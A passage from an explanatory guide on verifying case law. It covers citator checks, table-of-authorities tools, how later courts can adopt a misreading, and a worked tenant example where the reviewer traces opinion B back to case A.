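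4. **Check what happened afterwards.** Look up the original source in a citator, and do the same for the opinion that led you to it. Read the later cases that treat either one negatively, because a flag may concern a different issue. Vanderbilt University Library tells its students that this is the only way to know how far they can rely on such a case. Make sure the rule was in force on the date that matters for the dispute.

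Some tools speed up the second and fourth steps. Hunter's Query recommends the table of authorities in Westlaw or Lexis, which lists the cases an opinion cites with their citator symbols. The research service Descrybe has a citator that shows how an opinion analyzed the cases it cites, according to LawNext's *Free Legal Research Site Descrybe.ai Launches a Paid Suite* (2025). A list like this can lead a reviewer from opinion B to case A, but it may repeat B's account of A, so the reviewer still has to open case A.

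The fourth step matters even when the third has exposed a mistake, because later courts may have adopted the mistake as law, as happened with the headnote in *Santa Clara*. If a court of appeals had based a holding on opinion B's misreading of case A, the reviewer would tell the client that the rule is binding for now but that pointing out the misreading could help on appeal.

In the tenant's case, no later court has adopted the mistake. The reviewer opens opinion B, follows its citation to case A, and reads that the court granted the motion and the court of appeals agreed. A citator search shows that case A is still good law. The tenant's claim would fail, and the reviewer has had to read one opinion that the tool didn't cite.
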